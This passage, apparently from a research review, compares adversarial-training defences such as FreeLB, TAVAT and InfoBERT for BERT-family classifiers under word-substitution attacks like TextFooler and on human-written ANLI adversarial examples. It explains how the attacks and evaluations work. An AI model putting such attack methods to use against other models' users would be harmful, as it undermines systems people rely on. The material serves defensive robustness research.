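Accuracy drops most clearly on tasks that require more than classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences. Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base on RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions from school exams. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 65.3%, SMART 63.3%, PGD 63.0% and FreeLB 62.8%. Across RACE and four other tasks, including dialogue comprehension and recognizing names, FreeLB averaged 56.4, almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning at 56.3, while PGD averaged 55.5. On a set of hard science exam questions, however, Zhu and colleagues report that FreeLB raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy from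 64.4% to 65.4%.

Whether FreeLB lowers accuracy can depend on the step size. On HellaSwag, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 39.4%, Wu and colleagues got 36.6% from FreeLB with a step size of 0.1 and 39.8% with 0.001. Their radius was 0.1, which by FreeLB's formula gives a random start with a norm of about 0.06. With steps of 0.001, the perturbation was therefore almost entirely random noise, so the run that avoided the loss of accuracy involved little adversarial training.

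## Which method holds up best on sentiment and news classification?

Embedding perturbations clearly protect BERT on film reviews and news items in the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, where FreeLB++ does best. In the 2025 benchmark by Wang and Lin, however, the same kind of training hardly protects models that classify single sentences. Among the original methods, TAVAT has the most consistent results, though its lead is usually small.

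### Limited attacks on IMDB and AG News

Earlier results were hard to compare because papers set different limits on the share of words an attack could change and used different synonym lists. Li and colleagues therefore tested eleven defences under one set of rules. They trained BERT with each defence on IMDB and AG News, then ran TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack directly against every model, using 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset. They measured clean accuracy on the whole test set.

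The attackers followed the rules described in the first section, including caps on queries and on the share of words changed (30% in AG News, 10% in IMDB). Li and colleagues allowed 50 candidate replacements per word because allowing more barely reduced accuracy under attack any further. The defenders could not use the attackers' synonym lists.

| Training | AG News, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
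|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

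All five methods improve on ordinary training under every attack. With 1,000 texts, the difference between two models has a standard error of about two points, so the results don't show whether FreeLB or TAVAT is better on either dataset. InfoBERT matches them on AG News but scores about 10 points lower on IMDB. Its settings came from the original paper, which tuned them for other tasks, and may not suit long reviews.

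FreeLB++ leads plain FreeLB by 16 to 20 points on IMDB, where TextFooler needed an average of 1,026 queries per review against FreeLB++ and 605 against FreeLB. On AG News, FreeLB++ leads FreeLB by 20 points under TextFooler and 23 under TextBugger, but under BERT-Attack it trails FreeLB by 2.1 points and TAVAT by 3.2. The gap to FreeLB could be chance, but BERT-Attack also needed fewer queries against FreeLB++ (386) than against FreeLB (417).

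The comparison favours FreeLB++ in one respect. Li and colleagues, who developed it, chose its step count for robustness but ran the other methods with settings from their original papers. FreeLB's developers had chosen its settings for clean accuracy. When Li and colleagues searched over the perturbation radius, PGD and FreeLB came much closer to FreeLB++, so part of its lead comes from tuning.

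On IMDB, the closest rival to FreeLB++ is SAFER, which makes many copies of a text, replaces words in them with random synonyms, and averages the model's outputs. SAFER kept 39.5% accuracy under TextFooler, 40.0% under TextBugger and 38.5% under BERT-Attack. Only the TextFooler result is clearly below that of FreeLB++. But SAFER's clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower than that of FreeLB++, and it ran the model on 16 copies of every review, whereas a model trained with FreeLB++ runs at normal speed. On AG News, SAFER used 100 copies and kept only 31.8% accuracy under TextFooler, about the same as FreeLB.

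SAFER's result also depends on how it combines the copies. When Li and colleagues switched from averaging the copies' outputs to voting, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. They attribute the gain to voting hindering the attack, not to a better model. Voting gives nearly all-or-nothing scores, so replacing one word rarely changes them, and TextFooler cannot use them to identify which replacements bring it closer to success. They therefore recommend averaging when comparing defences.

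Three defences outside the table also beat FreeLB++ under BERT-Attack on AG News. RanMASK, which averages predictions over copies with randomly hidden words, kept 49.5% accuracy but lost 2.8 points on clean text. Adding attacked texts to the training data kept 42.9% and DNE kept 42.4%, both ahead of FreeLB++ by about one point or less. Training on attacked texts did much worse on IMDB, with 19.0% under TextFooler and 7.4% under BERT-Attack. A review has far more possible substitutions than a news item, and a fixed set of altered texts covers a smaller share of them.

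### Default attacks on SST-2 and MR

Wang and Lin considered two datasets and one model too narrow a test, so their benchmark has six datasets and four encoders: the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and the embedding model BGE-M3. Two of the datasets, SST-2 and MR, consist of single sentences from film reviews. MR has 8,530 training sentences, and the version of SST-2 used here has 6,920. GLUE's version of SST-2 has 67,000 training examples because it also includes phrases taken from the sentences.

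Wang and Lin attacked the entire test sets, 1,821 sentences for SST-2 and 1,066 for MR. They ran TextFooler and TextBugger with the default settings of TextAttack, a library of attack programs. These defaults do not cap the share of words an attacker may change. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT used the TextDefender defaults, with five steps of 0.03. Training lasted four epochs, and they chose the learning rate by clean accuracy on validation data. Each cell below gives accuracy under TextFooler, then under TextBugger.

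| Dataset | Model | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB | TAVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 6.6 / 28.1 | 8.7 / 34.3 | 8.6 / 31.8 | 10.7 / 34.3 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 7.8 / 31.5 | 8.8 / 34.2 | 6.4 / 36.9 | 9.2 / 37.4 |
| SST-2 | DeBERTa | 8.6 / 39.7 | 8.7 / 38.9 | 10.3 / 44.1 | 11.0 / 47.0 |
| SST-2 | BGE-M3 | 6.6 / 38.0 | 6.6 / 40.1 | 6.4 / 39.4 | 6.7 / 40.5 |
| MR | BERT | 3.9 / 22.8 | 12.9 / 35.5 | 6.7 / 28.7 | 8.3 / 30.1 |
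| MR | RoBERTa | 6.8 / 31.8 | 6.3 / 34.3 | 5.5 / 33.6 | 6.2 / 32.5 |
| MR | DeBERTa | 9.9 / 34.2 | 5.4 / 30.1 | 8.6 / 34.8 | 10.6 / 38.4 |
| MR | BGE-M3 | 5.2 / 33.3 | 5.2 / 35.1 | 4.5 / 35.4 | 6.1 / 38.4 |

Under TextFooler, models trained with the three methods keep between 4.5% and 12.9% accuracy. Of the 24 results, 14 are higher than the undefended model's, 8 are lower and 2 are equal. On MR, all three methods slightly reduce RoBERTa's accuracy. The benefit is more consistent under TextBugger, where 22 of the 24 results are higher than the undefended model's, usually by two to seven points. Both exceptions are for DeBERTa trained with PGD.

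Ordinary label smoothing did better than all three methods. It moves a little of the target probability from the correct label to the others, so the model learns to be less certain. In all eight rows it beat the best embedding method under both attacks, with 12% to 22% accuracy under TextFooler. It added only about 10% to training time. However, Wang and Lin tried five strengths of smoothing and only one setting for each embedding method. Defences that change the temperature of the model's outputs during training scored higher, at 35% to 56%, though such scores need careful interpretation.

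In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), Wang, Lin and four co-authors report a second set of results for BERT on the same two datasets. They again trained for four epochs and attacked the whole test sets with default settings, but they chose the batch size as well as the learning rate for each model. Under TextFooler, PGD's accuracy on SST-2 was 12.6% instead of 8.7%, and TAVAT's on MR was 11.8% instead of 8.3%. Slightly different training can therefore change a result by as much as the defence appears to improve it, so a gap of a point or two in either paper is little reason to rank one method above another.

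### Where do the rankings agree?

The second paper also tests InfoBERT and adds two datasets, CR (customer reviews labelled by sentiment) and SUBJ (sentences labelled as subjective or objective). Yang and colleagues report further results for IMDB and AG News in their 2025 study of single-step training. They attacked 800 texts from each dataset with default settings. They ran the RoBERTa models themselves but copied most of the BERT figures from an earlier paper.

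The table lists these results alongside those of the two benchmarks. All figures are accuracies under TextFooler, and a dash means the study did not include the method.

| Dataset | Model | Attack | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB | TAVAT | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT | Limited | 19.1 | 24.8 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 31.8 |
| AG News | BERT | Default, copied figures | 20.5 | 37.2 | – | 39.7 | 29.2 |
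| IMDB | BERT | Limited | 10.3 | 26.0 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| IMDB | BERT | Default, copied figures | 24.5 | 26.3 | – | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | Default | 14.5 | 49.4 | – | 66.8 | 59.0 |
| SST-2 | BERT | Default, benchmark | 6.6 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 10.7 | – |
| SST-2 | BERT | Default, second paper | 6.3 | 12.6 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 8.3 |
| MR | BERT | Default, benchmark | 3.9 | 12.9 | 6.7 | 8.3 | – |
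| MR | BERT | Default, second paper | 5.4 | 11.4 | 7.3 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
| CR | BERT | Default | 4.0 | 14.6 | 11.7 | 15.2 | 10.1 |
| SUBJ | BERT | Default | 25.3 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 50.3 | 35.7 |

TAVAT comes first in seven of the eleven rows and within 1.2 points of first in three more. Its separate limit for each token may help, but no study in the table tests that feature separately. TAVAT's lead also depends on the attack. In the copied AG News figures, PGD scored 32.8% under BERT-Attack and TAVAT scored 23.7%.

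The two groups of researchers rank PGD and FreeLB differently. FreeLB leads in both of the limited comparisons, while PGD leads in all six others that include both methods, once by only 0.2 points. Perturbation size could explain the difference. In the radius sweep by Li and colleagues, FreeLB's lead largely disappeared as the radius grew, and the 2025 experiments on short texts used a radius too large to limit the search. DeBERTa is an exception, with FreeLB beating PGD on both SST-2 and MR.

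InfoBERT is the least predictable of the four. It beats PGD by almost 10 points with RoBERTa on IMDB but trails it by 11 on SUBJ. It never does worse than ordinary training, but its ranking in one study is a poor guide to its ranking in the next.

Results from another attack program, PWWS, support this order on short texts. PWWS replaces words with alternatives from WordNet, a dictionary of related words. The second paper reports that under this attack, accuracy on SST-2 fell to 13.8% for an undefended BERT, 24.0% with TAVAT, 22.3% with PGD, 20.9% with FreeLB and 19.0% with InfoBERT.

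The protection also carries over weakly to text from another source. BERT trained on SST-2 and attacked with TextFooler on customer reviews had an accuracy of 2.1% with ordinary training, 8.8% with PGD or TAVAT, 6.7% with FreeLB and 5.1% with InfoBERT. Training on customer reviews and attacking on SST-2 produced gains of one to three points. The paper also reports transfer between SST-2 and MR, but those figures don't test unfamiliar text, because both datasets draw on the same collection of film review sentences. BERT scored higher on SST-2 after training on MR (93.7%) than after training on SST-2 itself (92.1%), which suggests that the MR training data included SST-2 test sentences.

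The second paper's own method, PURE, was a better defence than any of the four methods. It finds the direction along which the token vectors in the last layer vary most, removes it, and otherwise trains in the ordinary way. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 30.4% on SST-2, 25.9% on MR, 37.2% on CR and 67.9% on SUBJ. PURE estimates the direction with a randomised calculation. With an exact calculation, its accuracy on SST-2 fell to 24.5%, still about twice that of PGD or TAVAT. The randomness may improve training, or it may make the model's answers harder for an attacker to interpret.

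None of these later comparisons includes FreeLB++ with its full number of steps. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) again includes only plain FreeLB, and its datasets cover fact-checking and reasoning instead of sentiment and news.

### Why do the two benchmarks disagree?

The benchmarks differ in attack limits, text length, training data size and defence settings. Most of these changed together, but the other experiments help separate their effects.

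Attack strength accounts for much of the disagreement. Zhu, Gu and colleagues let attacks on SST-2 change at most 15% of the words. An undefended BERT kept 32.8% accuracy under TextFooler, about five times as much as in the benchmark without a cap. When an attack reduces accuracy almost to zero, even a useful defence can add only a few points.

Odds allow a fairer comparison. The odds that an attacked text is still classified correctly are the share classified correctly divided by the share classified wrongly. The last column below shows how many times higher these odds are with FreeLB than with ordinary training. The papers do not include this calculation. All the figures are for BERT attacked with TextFooler.

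| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary | FreeLB | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Limited | 10.3 | 29.4 | 19.1 | 3.6 |
| AG News | Limited | 19.1 | 31.6 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| SST-2 | Limited | 32.8 | 42.7 | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| SST-2 | Default, benchmark | 6.6 | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| SST-2 | Default, second paper | 6.3 | 10.8 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| MR | Default, benchmark | 3.9 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
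| MR | Default, second paper | 5.4 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| CR | Default | 4.0 | 11.7 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| SUBJ | Default | 25.3 | 44.4 | 19.1 | 2.4 |

On SST-2, FreeLB multiplies the odds by 1.5 under the limited attack and by 1.3 or 1.8 under the default one. The defence is about equally useful against both, although it gains 10 points under the limited attack and 2 to 4 under the default one. On AG News, the multiplier is only slightly above this range. The benchmarks are therefore much closer in odds than in their headline figures, at least for BERT.

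Of these limits, the cap on the share of words changed makes the most difference to TextFooler. The query cap is 850 for a 17-word sentence, but TextFooler used an average of only about 90 queries on SST-2. On IMDB the cap is about 10,400, and attacking even FreeLB++ took only about 1,000. TextFooler already tries up to 50 candidates by default, and Li and colleagues took their similarity threshold from its settings.

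The shared rule of 50 candidates, however, seems to have made TextBugger stronger. In the limited benchmark, it used about 320 queries on AG News, as many as TextFooler. With default settings on SST-2, it used 41, fewer than half as many as TextFooler. This probably explains why TextBugger is much less damaging than TextFooler in the default benchmark but about as damaging in the limited one. Its figures are not comparable across the two benchmarks.

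Adversarial training can help a lot even when the training set is small. CR has only 3,394 training examples, half as many as SST-2, yet FreeLB more than triples the odds there. SUBJ has 8,000, about as many as MR, and PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT gain 19 to 25 points on it. Text length probably doesn't fully explain the differences in benefit either, because SUBJ consists of single sentences. The task itself may matter more. BERT is 97.4% accurate on clean SUBJ sentences and 85.6% on MR, so it probably separates subjective from objective sentences by a wider margin than positive from negative ones, leaving fewer SUBJ sentences close to being misclassified.

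Length may still matter on IMDB. A long review usually expresses its sentiment many times, so a model that reacts a little less to each word could withstand many more substitutions. The RoBERTa results fit this idea. Yang and colleagues used the same default attack as Wang and Lin and also trained with five ascent steps, but PGD raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler by 35 points on IMDB and one point on SST-2, and lowered it slightly on MR. However, the copied BERT figures show almost no benefit on IMDB. The RoBERTa runs on IMDB also had more training data and lasted ten epochs instead of four, so we cannot conclude from them that length is the cause.

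The effect of the fixed settings is the hardest to judge because Wang and Lin did not vary them. Projection never takes effect with these settings, so their FreeLB is equivalent to FreeLB++ with five steps. Its perturbations were probably larger than those in the plain FreeLB runs of Li and colleagues, whose results resemble those for a radius of 0.01. Weak perturbations therefore probably don't explain the difference between the plain methods in the two benchmarks. More steps might not have helped much either, since going from FreeLB to FreeLB++ with 30 steps added only three points on SST-2 in the experiments of Zhu, Gu and colleagues.

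Short training is a more plausible weakness of the 2025 benchmark. Wang and Lin stopped training after four epochs and selected models by clean accuracy, but Yang and colleagues found on IMDB that robustness can keep rising long after clean accuracy has levelled off. Training RoBERTa on SST-2 for 4, 10 and 30 epochs, then attacking each model with and without a limit on the number of changed words, would show how much of the poor result is due to the training schedule and how much to the attack.

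## Which method holds up best on entailment?

InfoBERT combined with FreeLB scores highest on ANLI and on SNLI and MNLI texts altered by TextFooler. But its lead over SMART and ALUM on ANLI is small and could be due to chance, and the altered texts were made by attacking other models. In a benchmark of direct attacks on defended models, TAVAT usually keeps more accuracy than PGD and FreeLB on SciTail, but a defence that does not perturb embeddings does better still. That benchmark did not include InfoBERT.

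An entailment model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels how they are related. If the premise is "A young boy is playing in the sandy water," the hypothesis "There is a boy in the water" follows from it, so the label is entailment. "The boy is asleep in bed" is a contradiction, and "The boy is on holiday" is neutral, because it could be true or false given the premise.

Changing a single word can change the correct entailment label. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise that a kid in a red hat is running entails that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in a film review would rarely change its sentiment. A defence for entailment therefore has to make the model's predictions more stable without making it ignore small differences in wording that change the label.

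### How people wrote ANLI against the models

Each writer received a passage and a target label, typed a hypothesis, and saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. At least two other people then checked each hypothesis the model had misclassified. The test sets contain only hypotheses that passed this check, with 1,000 for each of the first two rounds and 1,200 for the third.

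The model in round 1 was a BERT-large trained on SNLI and MNLI. In rounds 2 and 3, writers tried to fool several RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds. The program picked one at random for each turn so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The share of collected hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18% in round 1 to 8% in round 2 and 9% in round 3.

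Nie and colleagues sorted 500 development examples from each round by the kinds of inference they required. On average, 58% involved reasoning or outside facts, 27% involved numbers, and 22% depended on relations between words, such as synonyms.

### ANLI scores without ANLI training data

Wang and colleagues first trained models only on SNLI and MNLI, so the models had not seen the writers' tricks. The table gives RoBERTa-large's test accuracy in percent.

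| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.2 | 27.6 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| FreeLB | 48.1 | 30.4 | 26.3 | 34.4 |
| InfoBERT without FreeLB | 47.3 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 36.2 |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 50.0 | 30.6 | 29.3 | 36.2 |

The standard error of an accuracy p on 3,200 items is √(p(1 − p)/3,200), which is 0.8 to 0.9 points for the ANLI scores here. The standard error of the difference between two models is up to 1.2 points, and less if they tend to get the same items wrong. A gap of 2.5 points is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of test items, but a gap of one or two points might.

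By this standard, InfoBERT's gain of 3.0 points over ordinary training is larger than chance would usually produce, but chance could explain FreeLB's gain of 1.2 points and InfoBERT's lead of 1.8 over FreeLB. Differences between laboratories can be as large as these two smaller gaps. Nie and colleagues also trained a plain RoBERTa on SNLI and MNLI, and theirs scored 31.1%, 2.1 points less than the one in the table.

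Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, so plain RoBERTa does no better than chance overall. Its scores in rounds 2 and 3 are well below chance because people wrote those items to fool RoBERTa. Nearly all of InfoBERT's gain comes from these two rounds, where its scores move closer to 33%. Random guessing would beat plain RoBERTa by even more in round 3, about 8.5 points. The improvement shows that InfoBERT shares fewer of plain RoBERTa's mistakes, but it is weak evidence of better inference.

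BERT-large scored 26.5% with ordinary training, 27.4% with FreeLB, 28.7% with InfoBERT alone and 28.2% with both. All four scores are below chance.

### ANLI scores with ANLI training data

Adding the ANLI training set and an entailment version of the fact-checking dataset FEVER to the training data makes the test more informative, because the models then score well above chance. The table again shows RoBERTa-large's test accuracy. Wang and colleagues took the SMART and ALUM figures from those methods' own papers instead of running the methods themselves, to save compute.

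| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 |
| FreeLB | 73.3 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 56.2 |
| SMART | 72.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| ALUM | 72.3 | 52.1 | 48.4 | 57.0 |
| InfoBERT without FreeLB | 73.9 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 57.3 |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 75.5 | 51.4 | 49.8 | 58.3 |

InfoBERT with FreeLB leads SMART by 1.2 points and ALUM by 1.3. Both gaps are larger than the error of a single score but about the same size as the error of a difference between two scores, so the order of these three methods is uncertain. No method leads in every round.

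The figures for ordinary training are identical to those of Nie and colleagues in every round, so they probably come from that paper too. Weighted by the number of items, the three round scores average 55.0%, but the reported total is 53.7%. The round scores match the total in every other row of the table and of Nie and colleagues' main results, so one of the four figures for ordinary training is probably a misprint. If the round scores are right, FreeLB's gain shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.2, and InfoBERT's from 4.6 to 3.3. Only InfoBERT's gain would then still be clearly larger than chance could explain.

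FreeLB's gain also looks doubtful on the development set, where plain RoBERTa scored 55.5%, FreeLB 55.3% and InfoBERT with FreeLB 58.3%. InfoBERT leads FreeLB by 3.0 points on the development set and 2.1 on the test set. Chance in the choice of items is unlikely to explain both gaps. But Wang and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs, so random variation in training could still explain them.

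The original SMART and ALUM papers overstate the gains over plain RoBERTa. Jiang and colleagues report a test-set gain of 7.4 points for SMART, and Liu and colleagues report 7.3 points for ALUM. Both subtract a baseline of 49.7%, which is plain RoBERTa's accuracy on only the test items by writers whose work never appears in the training data. On the whole test set, the gains are 3.4 and 3.3 points, or about 2 if plain RoBERTa's accuracy there is actually 55.0%. SMART has a clearer advantage when ANLI is the only training data, with 56.9% against 51.9% for plain RoBERTa.

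ALUM is also trained differently. Its 57.0% comes from a RoBERTa that received 100,000 further steps of adversarial pre-training, which took seven days on two 16-GPU machines, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned this model with SMART instead, its accuracy on the ANLI development set rose another 1.1 points, from 57.7% to about 58.8%, slightly above InfoBERT's 58.3%. The gains from adversarial pre-training and adversarial fine-tuning can evidently add up.

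BERT-large scored 49.3% on the test set with ordinary training, 50.2% with FreeLB and 51.2% with InfoBERT plus FreeLB. Wang and colleagues list ALUM's 50.1% in the same group, but that score is for the smaller BERT-base. BERT-base scored 47.4% with ordinary pre-training, so ALUM improved it by 2.7 points, more than either fine-tuning method improved BERT-large.

None of these methods makes much use of the premise in the later rounds. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa on only the hypotheses from the same data. It scored 46.3% in round 2 and 42.8% in round 3, 2.6 and 1.6 points below plain RoBERTa. InfoBERT with FreeLB beats this hypothesis-only model by 5.1 and 7.0 points, a real improvement but a small margin for a task of comparing two texts.

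Later ANLI results show that replacing RoBERTa with a newer model helped far more than any of the training methods. *MAT* (2023), which treats adversarial training as a game with randomised strategies, reports 74.7%, 51.1% and 50.5% for RoBERTa-large in the three test rounds. The weighted average of these scores is within a tenth of a point of InfoBERT's 58.3%. Wu and colleagues raised the best ANLI score from 68.1% to 69.3% by pre-training DeBERTa-large with CreAT, and even the earlier score is more than nine points above InfoBERT's.

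### What the TextFooler tests measure

Wang and colleagues also tested InfoBERT on word substitutions. They sampled 1,000 examples each from SNLI and MNLI and ran TextFooler against plain versions of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. Then they gave the altered texts to all the models, which they had trained only on SNLI and MNLI. For the defended models, these are transferred attacks, since TextFooler never queried them. The table uses the matched part of MNLI.

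| Model | Training | SNLI, made against BERT | MNLI, made against BERT | SNLI, made against RoBERTa | MNLI, made against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.9 | 57.0 |
| BERT | InfoBERT without FreeLB | 36.7 | 43.5 | 45.4 | 57.2 |
| BERT | FreeLB | 46.6 | 60.0 | 50.5 | 64.0 |
| BERT | InfoBERT with FreeLB | 50.8 | 61.3 | 52.6 | 65.6 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 56.6 | 68.1 | 19.4 | 24.9 |
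| RoBERTa | InfoBERT without FreeLB | 59.8 | 69.8 | 42.5 | 50.3 |
| RoBERTa | FreeLB | 60.4 | 70.3 | 41.2 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa | InfoBERT with FreeLB | 62.3 | 73.2 | 43.4 | 56.9 |

Plain BERT scores 0.0% because TextFooler kept changing words until this model gave the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues probably kept only the texts on which the attack succeeded, since the scores are exactly zero. Plain RoBERTa still classifies 19.4% and 24.9% of the texts altered to fool it correctly. Either that set includes failed attacks or the tested copy of RoBERTa differs from the attacked one. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

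The largest gains in the table are therefore the least informative. InfoBERT without FreeLB raises BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 0.0% to 36.7% on texts made against plain BERT, but only from 44.9% to 45.4% on texts made against RoBERTa. If InfoBERT had made BERT generally harder to fool, both scores should have risen clearly. A retrained model can avoid many of the attacked copy's errors simply because it is a different model. In the first round of ANLI, for example, the BERT that the writers attacked scores 0.0% by design, while the plain BERT that Wang and colleagues trained on the same two datasets scores 21.8%.

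The missing control is a second plain BERT, trained with another random seed and tested on the same texts. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the 36.7% is due to InfoBERT.

Texts made against the other model avoid this problem, since they favour neither ordinary training nor the defences. On these texts, FreeLB adds 5.6 points on SNLI and 7.0 on MNLI for BERT, and 3.8 and 2.2 for RoBERTa. Combining it with InfoBERT adds another 1.6 to 2.9 points. With 1,000 texts, the error of a difference is up to about 2.2 points, so none of these extra gains is conclusive on its own. But the combination beats FreeLB alone in all eight comparisons in the table, which suggests a small real benefit.

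*CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) found similar gains for FreeLB on another fixed set of SNLI texts from TextFooler. Accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.1% for BERT-base and from 55.1% to 58.1% for RoBERTa-base. *SemAttack* (2022), which introduces a different word-level attack, found that FreeLB improved robustness only slightly. SNLI texts made with this attack against BERT also fooled a very large DeBERTa 90.5% of the time, so transferred attacks can be severe, depending on how the attack chooses its words.

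A good score on transferred texts shows that a model does not share the particular weaknesses of the attacked one, but it may still do badly when attacked directly. In Jin and colleagues' tests on SNLI, a plain BERT kept 59.3% and 67.7% accuracy on texts that had fooled two older entailment models, ESIM and InferSent, but only 4.0% when TextFooler attacked it directly.

They also tested the reverse direction, using texts made against BERT. Undefended InferSent, which is less accurate than BERT on clean text, classified 58.2% of them correctly, more than the 50.8% that BERT with InfoBERT and FreeLB scored in the table above. The two sets of texts differ, but the comparison shows that a model can score well on transferred texts without any defence.

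Some altered texts also have the wrong label. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 altered SNLI examples, the answers matched those for the original texts 85% of the time, compared with 92% for film reviews. Wang and colleagues list a case in which TextFooler changed "boy" to "man" in the hypothesis about the boy in the water, and BERT switched from entailment to contradiction. They count this as a valid attack, but a young boy is not a man, so BERT's new answer is defensible. A model that labels every text correctly could score well below 100% on a test that includes such examples.

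Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern for question answering on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds misleading sentences to passages. RoBERTa's F1 score, a measure of overlap with the right answer, was 72.9 with ordinary training, 76.3 with FreeLB, 78.5 with InfoBERT and 78.0 with both. But InfoBERT scored below plain RoBERTa on AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarial texts for several tasks, according to *Adversarial GLUE* (2021).

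### Direct attacks on entailment models

Direct attacks leave plain BERT with very few correct answers on SNLI and MNLI, even though they usually change only the hypothesis. TextFooler cut accuracy to 4.0% on SNLI and 9.6% on matched MNLI. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to choose its edits, cut accuracy to 2.0% and 0.9% with only 13 to 15 queries per example.

Jin and colleagues also attacked a defended model directly on SNLI. They added TextFooler's successful adversarial examples to BERT's training data, retrained the model and repeated the attack. Accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 8.3%. This gain is far smaller than the 40 or 50 points that separate a defended model from the one TextFooler attacked in the transferred results, though this defence trains on real word changes instead of embedding perturbations.

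The best direct evidence on entailment for PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT comes from SciTail. In their 2025 benchmark, Wang and Lin attacked four models on all 2,126 test pairs. Each cell gives accuracy under TextFooler, then under TextBugger.

| Model | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB | TAVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 44.45 / 32.22 | 50.19 / 32.69 | 47.04 / 32.60 | 52.21 / 30.48 |
| RoBERTa | 42.80 / 31.70 | 43.27 / 31.42 | 44.21 / 31.51 | 46.38 / 34.71 |
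| DeBERTa | 47.04 / 33.82 | 43.32 / 30.39 | 47.04 / 33.68 | 50.19 / 39.98 |
| BGE-M3 | 44.97 / 35.32 | 49.81 / 38.85 | 50.66 / 40.36 | 50.80 / 42.00 |

TAVAT has the highest accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons. The error of a difference is about 1.5 points here, so for BERT under TextFooler, TAVAT's gain of 7.8 points and PGD's gain of 5.7 are well beyond chance, while FreeLB's gain of 2.6 is less certain. Protection against TextFooler's synonyms evidently need not extend to TextBugger's misspellings, since none of the three methods clearly helps BERT under TextBugger, and TAVAT's accuracy there is 1.7 points below that of ordinary training.

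The gains on entailment are also modest in relative terms. Under TextFooler, FreeLB multiplies BERT's odds of a correct answer by 1.1, and TAVAT multiplies them by 1.4. On sentiment and news, FreeLB multiplies them by 1.3 to 3.6.

Undefended models keep far more accuracy on SciTail than on SNLI, possibly because SciTail has only two labels, entailment and neutral. Replacing a key word easily breaks an entailment but rarely creates one, so most neutral pairs might survive any attack. Jin and colleagues noticed a similar imbalance in fake news detection, where TextFooler could easily make real news look fake but had much more trouble making fake news look real. Wang and Lin do not report results by label, so it is unclear whether the defences help with the vulnerable pairs.

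Ordinary label smoothing beat all three methods on single-sentence sentiment but not on entailment, where TAVAT is ahead of it in six of the eight comparisons. The benchmark's own method, which adjusts the temperature of the model's outputs during training, again scored highest, with 54.5% for BERT under TextFooler and 49.9% under TextBugger.

### When a small change should alter the answer

All these attacks rely on the correct label staying the same. Wang, Ding and colleagues tested the opposite case with contrast sets, which are test examples that people have edited slightly so that the label changes. BERT-base was 89.8% accurate on the original SNLI examples but only 73.0% on the edited ones. FreeLB lowered accuracy on the edited examples to 71.4% for BERT-base, and from 75.2% to 74.6% for RoBERTa-base.

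Wang, Ding and colleagues argue that training a model to keep its answer under small changes makes it less sensitive to changes in meaning. FreeLB's two drops in accuracy are small and could each be chance, but it also lowered accuracy on edited IMDB reviews for both models. The paper's own method, CLINE, continues RoBERTa's pre-training with pairs of altered sentences, one that keeps the original meaning and one that changes it. CLINE raised accuracy on the edited SNLI examples from 75.2% to 76.0%, but its 55.4% accuracy on the TextFooler texts was almost the same as plain RoBERTa's 55.1%. Fine-tuning the CLINE model with FreeLB raised accuracy on the TextFooler texts to 58.7%, but the paper does not report that combination's accuracy on the edited SNLI examples.

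## How far can the robustness figures be trusted?

Measured accuracy under attack is too high if the attack misses texts that would fool the model, which can happen when the model is extremely confident in its predictions. It is too low if poor word replacements change a text's meaning and the test still counts the original label as correct.

### How extreme confidence misleads an attack

A classifier computes a number for each label, called a logit, and predicts the label with the largest one. The softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities:

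P(c) = e^(l_c / T) / Σ e^(l_i / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. With two labels, the probability of the predicted label depends only on the difference d between the logits:

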